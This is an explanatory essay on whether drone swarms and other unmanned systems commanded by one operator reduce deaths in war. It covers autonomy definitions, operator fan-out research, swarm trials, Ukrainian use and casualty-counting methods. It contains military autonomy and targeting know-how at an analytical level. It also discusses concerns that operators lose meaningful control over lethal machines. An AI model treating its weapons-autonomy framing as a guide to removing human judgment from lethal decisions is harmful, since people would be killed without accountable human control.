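# Do unmanned systems commanded by one person reduce deaths in war?

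## What is claimed, and whose lives are counted?

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon that operates in the air, on land or at sea with no person aboard. Armed forces use them to watch the enemy, carry supplies, rescue the wounded and attack. Most still need at least one operator each, so the supply of trained operators limits how many an army can use at once. Armies and defence companies therefore want software, much of it using artificial intelligence (AI), to steer the machines so that one person can command a group. Some promoters of the idea say it will also reduce deaths.

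The claim that unmanned systems commanded by one person reduce deaths in war is hard to judge because people mean different things by it. A defence minister may mean that fewer of the country's own soldiers will die, while a diplomat may mean fewer civilians. Both may be talking about unmanned systems in general, although the new element is command by one person. No known study isolates the effect of one-person command on deaths. Most of the evidence concerns unmanned systems in general, so much depends on how far it applies to those commanded by one person.

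### Who steers, and who picks the target

Under one-to-one control, at least one operator steers each unmanned system. A US Army drone ambush works this way. Defense One (2025) reported that officers at an army gathering in Washington in October 2025 said such an ambush takes four soldiers: one flies the drone, one guards the team, one carries the equipment and one sets up the antennas. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh called that "the wrong math".

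Under one-to-many command, one person sets tasks for several unmanned systems at once and supervises them, while software handles movement and coordination. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how a Ukrainian assault battalion, the "Da Vinci Wolves", delivers cargo to the front this way. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans a route for each drone so that none collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, which the enemy can jam. The operator follows them all on one interface, switches between them with a click, and steers by hand, one drone at a time, only in the final minutes of the mission. The ministry reports that deliveries doubled within a month, but gives no casualty figures.

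A swarm is a group of unmanned systems that coordinate with one another and that a commander tasks as a group. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a simple one, in which ten quadcopters (small four-rotor drones) take off in formation and relay video to operators on the ground. In June 2026, the US company Shield AI announced a test in Oklahoma that shows the coordination more clearly. According to the company's own account, reported in InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a larger drone stayed high and relayed radio signals between the ground station and a set of fast strike drones. The company says staff loaded only a general plan before launch, and its software then changed the aircraft's courses and moved targets from one drone to another in flight without human intervention.

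People often use "swarm" for any large group of drones. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, calls what exists now "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation. He writes that swarms in the strict sense, whose members react together to new situations, have not appeared on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, though armed forces and companies have demonstrated something similar in live-fire trials. There is therefore almost no evidence yet of how such swarms affect the number of deaths in war.

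An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it in the policies of the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. They complain that it is very broad. It covers landmines, since nobody chooses the victim at the moment a mine explodes, and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. A mine can kill a farmer years after the fighting ends, and an interceptor can save everyone aboard a ship, so one cannot infer from the label whether deaths will rise or fall.

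The number of machines a person directs is separate from the question of who chooses the targets. The Ukrainian cargo drones are under one-to-many command but don't attack anyone. A landmine is autonomous and has no commander. In armed drones, though, one-to-many command and autonomous targeting tend to occur together, because a person overseeing twenty machines has a strong reason to let software choose the targets.

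### What the person still decides

Military writers usually distinguish three roles for the human. A person "in the loop", the most demanding role, approves each attack. Software may find a vehicle and propose to strike it, but nothing fires until the operator agrees. A person "on the loop" supervises attacks that go ahead unless that person stops them in time. A person "out of the loop" sets the task in advance, for instance by choosing an area, a period and a type of target, and then leaves the machine to carry it out.

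Approving attacks and supervising them differ in practice when the person does nothing. If an operator who must approve each attack gets distracted or loses the radio link, the attack does not happen, but if the same happens to a supervisor with a stop button, it goes ahead. One commander can also have different roles towards different machines in the same mission, approving strikes by one drone while another flies a search pattern unattended. Knowing that "a human was in command" is therefore not enough to tell what role the person had in a particular attack.

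A weapon can still be autonomous when a person supervises it. The Defense Department's definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override but that need no further input to attack. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) likewise treats the ability to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition.

United Nations negotiators have worked on the same boundary. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired their expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, told delegates in September 2026 that the deciding factor is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that reading, a drone that can choose and attack people unaided is an autonomous weapon even when its commander approves every strike. He also drew a distinction relevant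 to tasks set in advance. People planning an attack determine the targets if they identify a particular enemy formation themselves, but the machine selects the targets if they name only a category, such as tanks, and it works out which objects in that category to attack.

### Four counts of the dead

"Fewer deaths" can refer to at least four numbers: own losses, losses among enemy soldiers, losses among civilians, and total deaths on all sides. Own losses are the soldiers killed or injured on the side that uses the unmanned systems.

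Officials who praise unmanned systems mostly have their own side's losses in mind. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that such systems "put fewer people in the line of fire", by which she meant American service members. Hinote and Ryan (2024), who quote her, find her case for these systems consistent with the evidence from Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine and Gaza. An attacking army is usually trying to kill or disable enemy soldiers, so a commander may count a rise in enemy casualties as success.

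Claims about civilians come up more in diplomacy. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce negative effects in the context of the law of war, according to the automatic transcript on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* page. That is largely a claim about civilians, whom that law protects. The delegate gave no figures to support it.

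Total deaths are the sum of deaths among the attacker's soldiers, the defender's soldiers and civilians, so a fall in the attacker's deaths lowers the total only if deaths in the other two groups together rise by less. In a hypothetical assault without unmanned systems, the attacker loses 20 soldiers, the defender loses 30 and 5 civilians die, for a total of 55. If the attacker sends unmanned systems in front, it might lose 4 soldiers while the defender loses 48 and 8 civilians die. The attacker's deaths would fall by four fifths, but the total would rise to 60. Alternatively, the defenders might see that resistance is hopeless and surrender early, so that 4 attackers, 20 defenders and 3 civilians die, for a total of 27, about half the original toll. The technology alone does not determine which of these outcomes is closer to the truth.

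The result also depends on the period counted. If the attacker loses so little in each assault that it launches three that kill 27 people each, instead of one that kills 55, the total rises from 55 to 81. And if both sides acquire the machines, each side also loses soldiers to the other's machines. A soldier who is spared a dangerous supply run by a drone may still be killed in a trench by an enemy drone.

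### Machines against soldiers, or one commander against many operators

The familiar comparison is between machines and soldiers doing the same task. When a platoon at the front needs ammunition, soldiers can carry it across ground the enemy can hit, or a drone can fly it there. If the enemy shoots down the drone, no crew dies. Hicks's remark is an example of this comparison.

The effect of one-to-many command should be judged by comparing a single commander of many drones with a separate operator for each drone. The drones are uncrewed in both cases, so the lives that unmanned flight saves among crews don't count in favor of one-to-many command. The change can affect how many operators and helpers are within the enemy's reach and how many drones the force can send out together. It can also increase or reduce the care that goes into each attack.

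The two comparisons are easy to confuse in the case of the Ukrainian deliveries. Doubling the drone deliveries may have cut the number of trips soldiers made on foot or by vehicle. If so, one-to-many command kept people out of danger by letting more machines take over soldiers' work. But the extra flights may have brought extra supplies while the ground trips continued as before. The ministry's figure is consistent with both possibilities. To distinguish them, one would need to know how many people carried supplies forward before and after the change, and what happened to them.

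If a force with many drones under one commander is compared with a force that has no drones, most or all of the difference in deaths could come from the drones, so it is a mistake to credit the commander with the whole difference.

### Drake's case for one-to-many command

In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), Richard Drake makes one of the clearest arguments for having one person command many unmanned systems. He argues that Ukraine has shown what "attritable" systems (reusable machines cheap enough to lose) can do in large numbers, but that human attention limits how many can be used. Under one-to-one control, each additional drone brings another video feed and another set of decisions. Training an operator takes three to four weeks, and frequent software updates require more training. Some older drones need as many as 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance, piloting and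 targeting crews.

In the alternative Drake defends, the operator gives instructions such as "orbit and search this area" or "decoy here", and software navigates and keeps the machines out of one another's way. The operator still authorises attacks, so a person stays in the loop.

He expects three gains. First, a force gets more effect from each operator. Second, it becomes more survivable, because small teams can run many machines from protected positions, with fewer operators forward and fewer radio emissions for the enemy to detect. The teams can also spread out their control posts and move them often. Third, the machines can work together: one finds a target, another confirms it, another strikes, and another jams or serves as a decoy.

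Only the claimed gain in survivability is directly about deaths, and it concerns deaths on the side using the systems. The mechanism is believable, since an operator away from the front is less likely to be killed there, and fewer emissions should make a team harder to find. But Drake asserts the effect without measuring it, and he gives no casualty figures for any kind of unit. When he lists what buyers of such systems should prioritise, he includes operator workload, the speed of re-tasking and the speed with which new machines and payloads can join, but not casualties.

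The first two gains are also in tension, because both come from needing fewer operators per drone. Suppose ten operators fly ten drones, and new software lets each operator handle five. The army can keep its ten drones and withdraw eight operators from danger. Or it can keep all ten operators in place and fly fifty drones, which lets it attack far more often but exposes no fewer people. It can also choose something in between, but it cannot have both gains in full. Drake's theme is making "mass" usable, so the fifty drones seem closer to what he wants.

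The operators are only part of the team. In the American ambush, software that did the flying would replace one soldier out of four, and someone would still have to carry the equipment, guard the position and put up the antennas. Tollast writes in his RUSI commentary that in Ukraine, drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering support each operator. More drones per operator may mean more of this work near the front.

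Drake has a commercial stake in the answer. He has been managing director of Anduril UK, the British arm of an American defence company, since 2023, according to RUSI's *Dr Richard Drake* page. FlightGlobal reports that the company aims to perfect "one-to-many" autonomy with its Lattice software and is competing for British military contracts. His reasoning may still be sound, but his commentary lacks casualty data, which a buyer should want.

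Critics fear that one person in charge of many machines will lose real control over whom they kill, and that software will bring up targets faster than anyone can judge them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 seven states failed to secure negotiations on rules against machines killing without human control or accountability. Others fear that a government with few of its own soldiers at risk will use force more readily. *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare*, from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, questions the enthusiasm for drones as an alternative to deploying troops.

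## How many machines can one person command?

Drake's case for one-to-many command depends on how many drones one operator can handle. An operator with more machines than they can follow will leave some unattended, which is dangerous if the machines are armed. Unlike most evidence about unmanned systems and deaths, the research on this question is about one-to-many command itself, but the researchers measured delays, errors and mental workload and did not count casualties.

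### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out is an estimate of how many machines one operator can manage with acceptable performance. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood describe robots as leverage for the user's attention. One person can run more robots if each can work alone for longer and takes up less of that person's time when it needs help.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses two durations to calculate how many machines one person can command. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then spend on it to bring its performance back up.

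Suppose an operator looks after several identical drones that work independently of one another. When the operator turns away from one of them, it works acceptably for a period NT. Each of the others takes up IT of the operator's time, so the operator can attend to NT/IT others before the original drone needs help again. Counting that drone as well, fan-out is:

FO = NT/IT + 1

If each drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others in the meantime, so FO = 60/10 + 1 = 7. With eight drones, a full round would take 80 seconds, and each drone would spend 10 of those seconds below the threshold, waiting for its turn.

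Seven drones is a ceiling in the example because they would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite earlier research in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Four drones would keep the operator busy 57% of the time, and five just over 70%.

Cummings and Mitchell also object that the formula leaves out waiting. A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They therefore add waiting time (WT) to the time each interaction takes:

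FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each interaction in the example also involves 10 seconds of waiting, FO = 60/(10 + 10) + 1 = 4. This wait, which is short for someone watching a crowded screen, reduces the number of drones the operator can command from seven to four.

To see how much waiting happens in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. They compared four versions of the software. With the simplest, the operator did most of the work. The most automated one armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. When the researchers put the measured waiting times into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% with the most automated version and by up to 67% with the others.

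Problems the operator had not noticed caused 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Extra help from the software could make this worse. One version predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are uncertain, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. It is easier to believe that unnoticed problems cause most of the delay, since they did in both the easier and the harder sessions.

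Operators can also misjudge how long a machine can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the time a robot can work by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. It found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage, and by more as the operator's estimate gets further from the robot's real ability. In the example above, an operator who checks every 30 seconds on a drone that could safely go 60 gets a fan-out of 4 instead of 7. Leaving the drone alone for 90 seconds would be worse, because it would work badly for the last 30 seconds of every round.

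### Why no fixed number holds

Neglect time and interaction time depend on the job, the surroundings and the software, so fan-out does too. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot can go unattended for longer in an open space than in a cluttered one with many possible paths. A lower performance threshold also lengthens neglect time, so a commander who accepts that a search drone will miss some vehicles can leave it alone for longer than one who wants it to find them all. A commander who demands more careful work from each machine can therefore command fewer of them, and with armed drones, that care may determine who is killed.

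Better software can raise the number of machines one person can command for the same job. In *Plan or not* (2014), a study of people working with a remote robot on a search-and-rescue task, fan-out was 1.66 when the robot could not plan for itself and 2.30 when it could. That is an increase of more than a third, but it still means only about two robots per person. In simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review, operators controlled from one to 12 aircraft.

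It is harder to work out how many robots one person can command when the robots differ. Crandall and colleagues test whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. One robot that needs attention too often can make the whole team fail. For example, four drones might each need 10 seconds of attention, with three able to work alone for 60 seconds but the fourth for only 20. This team fails because the operator needs 30 seconds to attend to the other three.

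The formula also assumes that the operator attends to the machines one at a time, but a commander can task a whole swarm with a single order. Researchers call the ideal "scale invariance", meaning that the commander's work stays the same however many machines the swarm has. If software achieved this, fan-out as the formula defines it would no longer limit the swarm's size.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

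The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried swarm command on a large scale in its OFFSET programme, which held six field exercises in mock towns at military training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, using data from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

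The robots were small commercial drones and ground rovers. Their commander was in a nearby building and couldn't see them directly, but followed them through a virtual-reality headset as symbols on a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander launched each phase of a mission plan the team had prepared, then added orders as information came in, such as to survey a particular building. Software could pick suitable vehicles close to the building, and the vehicles planned their own routes. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

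Printed tags around the town stood for enemies, civilians, explosives and high-value targets. A robot could "neutralise" an enemy by getting close enough to exchange Bluetooth signals, and some tags could neutralise robots in the same way.

The "100" in the title includes both real and simulated robots. On 16 November, one commander began with 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 virtual vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. Fewer would have been working at any one moment, since the drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and the scenario disabled many vehicles early. For the largest shift, the team set out 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared the work and deployed 110 vehicles between them.

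Adams and colleagues estimated each commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone recorded speech and a meter measured noise. Neural networks from an earlier laboratory study turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, auditory and speech load. The researchers combined these four estimates and a value for visual load into one score, and counted 60 or above as overload. About every ten minutes, they also asked the commanders to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue.

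Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 (about 3%) reached the overload threshold. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts and clustered in certain periods. On 16 November, when distinguished visitors came to watch, the commander launched everything at once and then hurried to clear jams of drones over the launch area. About 16% of the estimates from those 35 minutes reached the threshold, compared with less than 5% in the rest of the shift.

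The longest unbroken overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the mobile network linking the robots kept failing and the commander was struggling to get just 30 virtual vehicles going. One commander recalled feeling "red lined" when the software could not be relied on to choose vehicles and the commander had to pick each one by hand. At another point, the position data ran half a minute or more behind. "We were flying blind," the commander said. An enemy with jammers would try to cause such network failures, which in the formula shorten every machine's neglect time at once and lengthen each interaction.

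The 3% overload figure may be too low. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker with the headset, so they estimated visual load using an average from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. That average does not rise when the display gets crowded, and this commander's job depended heavily on watching the display. But stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical load, so some of the recorded overload may have been nerves.

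Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions. A typical mission was to gather information in the town, find the high-value target and secure it, but the researchers give no score for how much of this each shift achieved. On the visitors' day, the team aimed to get every working vehicle into the launch zone, launch them all immediately and keep them busy for half an hour. Near the end of the last shift, a commander tried to send five drones against a fortified target that required several robots at once, but only one drone took off.

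Nobody was under fire in these exercises, and nobody measured casualties. The only "losses" were robots that the scenario put out of action. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and during their shifts other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and passed on instructions about what to do next. The tags also removed the hardest part of the job in a real town, judging whether a person is a civilian or a fighter. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload. Their exercise is good evidence that one trained person can send about a hundred largely self-managing vehicles around a town, but it provides little evidence of whether that person could make sound decisions about attacks.

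### When the swarm grows or shrinks

In combat, a swarm would rarely stay the same size for long, because the enemy shoots drones down, batteries run out and replacements arrive. Larger groups demand more of the operator. In *From One to Many* (2024), people who worked with a larger number of active robots showed greater emotional arousal and higher mental load, though they also felt more absorbed in the task.

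Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how changes in swarm size affect operators' workload. They ran two online studies, one with 16 participants and the other with 18. Each participant watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones, in four colours, flying across a map. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished. The participant then named its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones varied between clips, so the researchers could compare, for example, a clip of 12 drones that followed another clip of 12 with one that followed a clip of 10 or 20.

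When the number of drones changed by only two, the direction of the change hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect workload. Participants found a given number as easy as usual or easier after controlling a slightly smaller group, and as hard as usual or harder after a slightly larger one, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases, while the differences in workload faded.

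Hunt and colleagues interpret the fading as a mental "reset" after a shock, but the evidence for that is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, but the ratings moved less. However, several participants said afterwards that sudden increases were stressful or confusing, which does support the idea of a shock.

The drop in accuracy after a large increase is the more worrying result for a commander in battle, because reinforcements that arrive all at once could make the commander worse at following the swarm just as it grows. If the findings on small decreases carry over, gradual losses might not make the swarm much easier to follow. But spotting a missing dot is very different from commanding armed drones. Hunt and colleagues note that software could often flag a lost drone, and that operators would spend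 more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

### What operators manage in the field

In live-fire tests and in the war in Ukraine, one person has commanded far fewer than a hundred machines. Army Recognition's *Auterion Conducts First U.S. Kinetic Drone Swarm Strike Controlled by Single Operator* (2026) reports that one operator directed three strike drones that destroyed three separate targets at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 13 January 2026. The figure comes from Auterion, which makes the software. The operator set the objectives and authorised the use of force, while software flew the drones, kept them apart and guided them onto the targets. Auterion called the model of one pilot per drone "obsolete", but a test of three drones on a range, with no enemy to jam them or shoot back, is weak evidence for so broad a claim.

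Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns up to five heavy bombers to one pilot. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, the target can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. Each bomber follows a route planned by software, and the pilot connects to it for a few minutes to line up the strike. Operators in the "Da Vinci Wolves" also steer their cargo flights by hand only near the end.

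The formula helps explain why bombers suit this arrangement. If a bomber flies alone for 50 minutes per mission and "a few minutes" means five, fan-out is 50/5 + 1 = 11. The unit's limit of five is less than half that. One reason may be that bombers have to wait for the pilot. If five reached their targets together, the last would have to circle for 20 minutes while the pilot dealt with the other four, so the pilot has to space them out. A shortage of aircraft or bombs could also keep the number down.

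Ground robots need an operator's attention far more often than the bombers do. DevDroid, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told the same outlet's source that its robots drive themselves only across short stretches without a radio link, after which the operator takes over again. Cratered roads keep their neglect time short, so one operator can't look after many of them, even in an army where one pilot runs five bombers.

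Reported figures vary more widely for Swarmer, a Ukrainian company whose software coordinates drones from different manufacturers. An officer who uses the software says in the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor that his unit usually flies three drones together, often one to observe and two to strike. Other units have flown up to eight, and tests have reached 25. The company says that real deployments have involved more than 10 drones, according to United24 Media, and it is aiming for 100. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that the software could handle 20 or more drones per operator, but that actual use involved fewer.

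The officer's figure of three is the best guide to ordinary missions, because he is describing what his unit does, while a company looking for customers and investors benefits from reporting a high maximum. None of these accounts shows what limits the number. It could be the operator's attention, since each decision to attack would require it, but radio links, the supply of drones or the size of a typical target could matter just as much.

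Newer announcements have added few firm numbers. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* (2026) reports an Israeli manufacturer's claim that it has shown one operator controlling several aircraft. The Aviationist (2026) reported that Shield AI, which ran the June test in Oklahoma, planned an autumn 2026 demonstration of one operator commanding a swarm. Shield AI's software is meant to coordinate drones including LUCAS, an American attack drone. At a British demonstration covered by Janes, a company speaker said the industry still has to overcome the traditional ratio of one controller per drone.

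Counting drones per operator can also leave out the rest of the crew. Swarmer's founder told Defense One that the company's software cuts the people needed for a mission from nine to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. The officer gives the same figures. His unit usually uses three drones, so a mission now needs one person per drone instead of three. If all nine people would have worked within the enemy's reach, each mission now exposes six fewer. Further automation may not shrink the crew any more. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, a drone unit, told a source cited by Euromaidan Press that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people.

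## How are deaths and injuries in war counted?

Finding out whether one-to-many command reduces deaths requires counting the dead, which is difficult in war. Armies hide their own losses, and bodies can lie unrecoverable for months. The available methods all cover war deaths in general. Some records show that a drone killed a particular person, but hardly any show how many machines the drone's operator was commanding.

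### One case at a time

The most careful method is casualty recording, in which investigators build a file on each person killed or injured. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, describes the procedure in its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), based on a decade of such work in Afghanistan, Iraq, Ukraine and elsewhere.

Investigators begin by deciding whom to count. In wartime, OHCHR has generally counted only people killed or injured directly by weapons. This leaves out someone who dies of a heart attack because no ambulance could get through, though the war may well have caused the death.

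The investigators then follow up every report that fits the definition. They ask how each source learned of the event and what motives the source might have. They usually want two more independent sources to confirm a piece of information, but one can be enough if the first is a reliable victim or eyewitness. Newspapers that all copied the same news agency don't count as separate sources.

A basic casualty file gives the place, date and type of the incident, the number of people killed or injured, the cause, the victims' status under the laws of war and the suspected perpetrator. Investigators then apply a standard of proof, which is how sure they must be before they add a case to the total. The UN prefers "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than the "beyond reasonable doubt" used in criminal trials.

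The United Nations Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) counts a civilian casualty only when the evidence is enough to convince "an ordinarily prudent observer" that the harm happened as described, according to its monthly update *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2025). The mission's staff draw on interviews, photographs, video, forensic reports, court papers and hospital data.

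Verification takes time, so totals for past months keep growing. In the United Nations' *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) for March 2026, HRMMU reported 211 civilians killed and 1,206 injured. The April issue raised the March figures to 216 killed and 1,242 injured. This increased total casualties by about 3%, which is too little to matter for most purposes.

The gaps are much larger where investigators cannot go. HRMMU believes its undercount is especially severe in cities such as Mariupol, which saw long and intense fighting in 2022. Its *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) for October reports 12 verified civilian deaths in Russian-occupied territory that month. Russian authorities' statements about individual incidents there added up to at least 90 deaths. HRMMU could not check most of these claims, and some of the 90 may not have been civilians. Frontliner's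 *The drone sees its target* reports that public information from the occupied areas is also becoming scarcer.

An HRMMU total is therefore a minimum, and comparing two places or periods can be misleading if investigators had better access to one of them. Stricter rules for including a death leave more deaths uncounted. In Syria, OHCHR included only killings for which it had the date, the place and the victim's first name, family name and father's name. This helped distinguish people with the same name, but it excluded every unidentified victim.

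### Lists of dead soldiers

HRMMU counts civilians, so anyone studying a force's own losses needs another source. The army usually has the best information but may not share it. Russia has not disclosed its battlefield losses since September 2022 (Hancock, 2026, *Official Data Shows 450,000 Russians Killed in War, Death Rate Accelerating*).

The independent Russian outlet Mediazona compiles a list, by name, of Russia's dead in the war with Ukraine. It works with the BBC's Russian service and a team of volunteers, who look for deaths in relatives' social media posts, local news and statements by regional authorities. The list had reached 292,000 names by 7 December 2026, according to Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026).

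Several people may post about the same dead man, so the volunteers have to check for repeats. When the list passed 100,000 names in March 2025, they still had 10,269 obituaries to review. Mediazona warned against simply adding the two numbers together, according to Meduza's *Journalists confirm deaths of 100,000 Russian soldiers in Ukraine* (2025).

The list also lags behind the fighting, because volunteers often find a name long after the death. *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (Basmat, 2026) reports 242,747 names in late August 2026. The list had grown by almost 50,000 names in a little over three months, but that doesn't mean 50,000 soldiers died in that time. To see whether losses fell after a change in tactics, one would have to sort the names by date of death, which the journalists knew in about 93% of cases, and wait for late names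 to be added.

In November 2026, hackers gave journalists a much fuller source: death records from Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency. The records had no names, and almost every death appeared in several versions because officials had added or corrected details. Mediazona's data team reduced nearly 45 million entries to 11,658,178 separate deaths from all causes. They found at least 490,000 soldiers among the dead registered by late September 2026 (Mediazona, *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead*, 2026).

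The journalists estimate the full toll at about 700,000, including 490,000 registered deaths. The other 210,000 or so are less certain because nobody has registered them yet. They include missing soldiers, many of whom the authorities will probably confirm dead, according to Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026). The registered deaths alone far exceed the 292,000 on the list of names, though the list covers about two more months.

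### Estimating the deaths on neither list

Such leaks are rare. Without one, researchers can compare two incomplete lists and use the overlap to estimate how many deaths both have missed.

Suppose one list has the names of 200 people who died in a battle and another has 150, with 60 people on both. Together they record 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 people. The first list includes 60 of the 150 people on the second, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the dead, the first should include about 40% of all the dead as well. Its 200 names would then be 40% of the total:

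200 × 150 / 60 = 500 deaths

On this estimate, 210 of the dead are on neither list.

The calculation works only if the lists are independent, meaning that people on one list are no more or less likely than others to be on the second. If both teams rely on the same local newspaper, they will find many of the same people. With 100 names in common, the estimate drops to 200 × 150 / 100 = 300, even if 500 people died. If the teams work mostly in different districts, they might share only 30 names, and the estimate rises to 1,000. If spelling differences cause a researcher to miss 10 of the original 60 matches, the estimate is 600 deaths instead of 500.

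Lists can be dependent even if their compilers never share a source, because some deaths are easier to find than others. Suppose 100 officers and 400 privates die, and each list includes 80 officers (80%) and 80 privates (20%). If the lists share 64 officers and 16 privates, the estimate for everyone together is 160 × 160 / 80 = 320, far below the true 500. Estimating the groups separately gives the correct totals of 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 officers and 80 × 80 / 16 = 400 privates.

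Mediazona and Meduza, another independent Russian outlet, split their data for this reason. Their second source is Russia's Probate Registry, a public database of inheritance cases. In *The deadliest year yet* (2025), Meduza explains that the named list is more complete for some years of death and some ages than for others, so no single multiplier can turn the list into a total.

The journalists look up the named soldiers in the registry to find what share of each age and social group has an inheritance case. They then divide the number of excess inheritance cases, those beyond what peacetime mortality would produce, by that share. If 60 of 200 named soldiers appear in the registry, the share is 30%, and 150 excess cases divided by 0.3 again gives 500 deaths.

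In May 2026, the outlets used this method to estimate that 352,000 Russian men aged 18 to 59 had died in the war by the end of 2025 (Mediazona, *352,000 deaths in four years*, 2026). About 90,000 of them were men whose deaths officials had registered at least 180 days late or whom courts had declared dead or missing, often because no body had been returned.

That part of the estimate is less certain. The journalists found 52,000 excess inheritance cases with late registration and converted them at the usual rate to estimate 90,000 deaths. As a check, court records show that in 2024 and 2025 courts received 86,500 more claims to declare people dead or missing than they would have at the pre-war rate. Some people were the subject of more than one claim, and a conservative count that allowed for this reduced the excess to 61,800.

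The usual rate of inheritance cases may also be wrong for soldiers whom courts declare dead. Meduza acknowledges in *Dead souls and counting* (2026) that these soldiers rarely appear on named lists, so nobody can check how many of them have inheritance cases. If their families open such cases more often than the families of other dead soldiers do, the estimate of 90,000 is too high.

The leaked Rosstat records later allowed Mediazona to check its earlier estimates against official data. It concluded that they had been largely accurate, and if anything too low for missing soldiers. Although the journalists were checking their own work, the result still strongly supports their method because Rosstat's records did not come from their list.

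### Surveys and strike video

Researchers who have no good lists of deaths can survey households. They choose homes at random, ask who has died since the war began and how, and scale up the answers. Suppose interviewers visit homes with 10,000 residents in a region of a million people and hear of 20 violent deaths, which suggests 2,000 in the region. Because 20 is a small number, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 1,200 to 3,100. The range is wider if the deaths cluster in a few neighbourhoods. A survey this imprecise could not detect a change in tactics that prevented 100 of the 2,000 deaths.

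Surveys also miss families who fled or who all died together, and interviewers cannot work safely near the front. The main advantage of surveys is that they can count deaths from hunger or lack of medical care. OHCHR accepts that counting such deaths may require sampling, but it keeps the results separate from casualty recording, which deals with specific people.

Armies that fly drones can count enemy casualties from their own video. Staff watch the recording of each strike, decide who died and add the result to a tally. This produces quick figures from places no investigator can reach, and each entry can include the time, location and weapon.

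Counting deaths from drone video is also easy to get wrong. A drone that dives into its target destroys its own camera on impact, so another drone has to film the result. In HRMMU's *Deadly Drones* (2025), a wounded man from the Kharkiv region told investigators that he had pretended to be dead so that the drone above him would not drop a second munition. Someone counting from that drone's video could easily have recorded him as dead.

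Video of a killing also does not establish whether the victim was a civilian or a soldier. A local official from Antonivka, near Kherson, told the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine that a Russian drone had killed a 71-year-old man as he walked down the street. Someone later posted video of the killing online and described the victim as a Ukrainian soldier.

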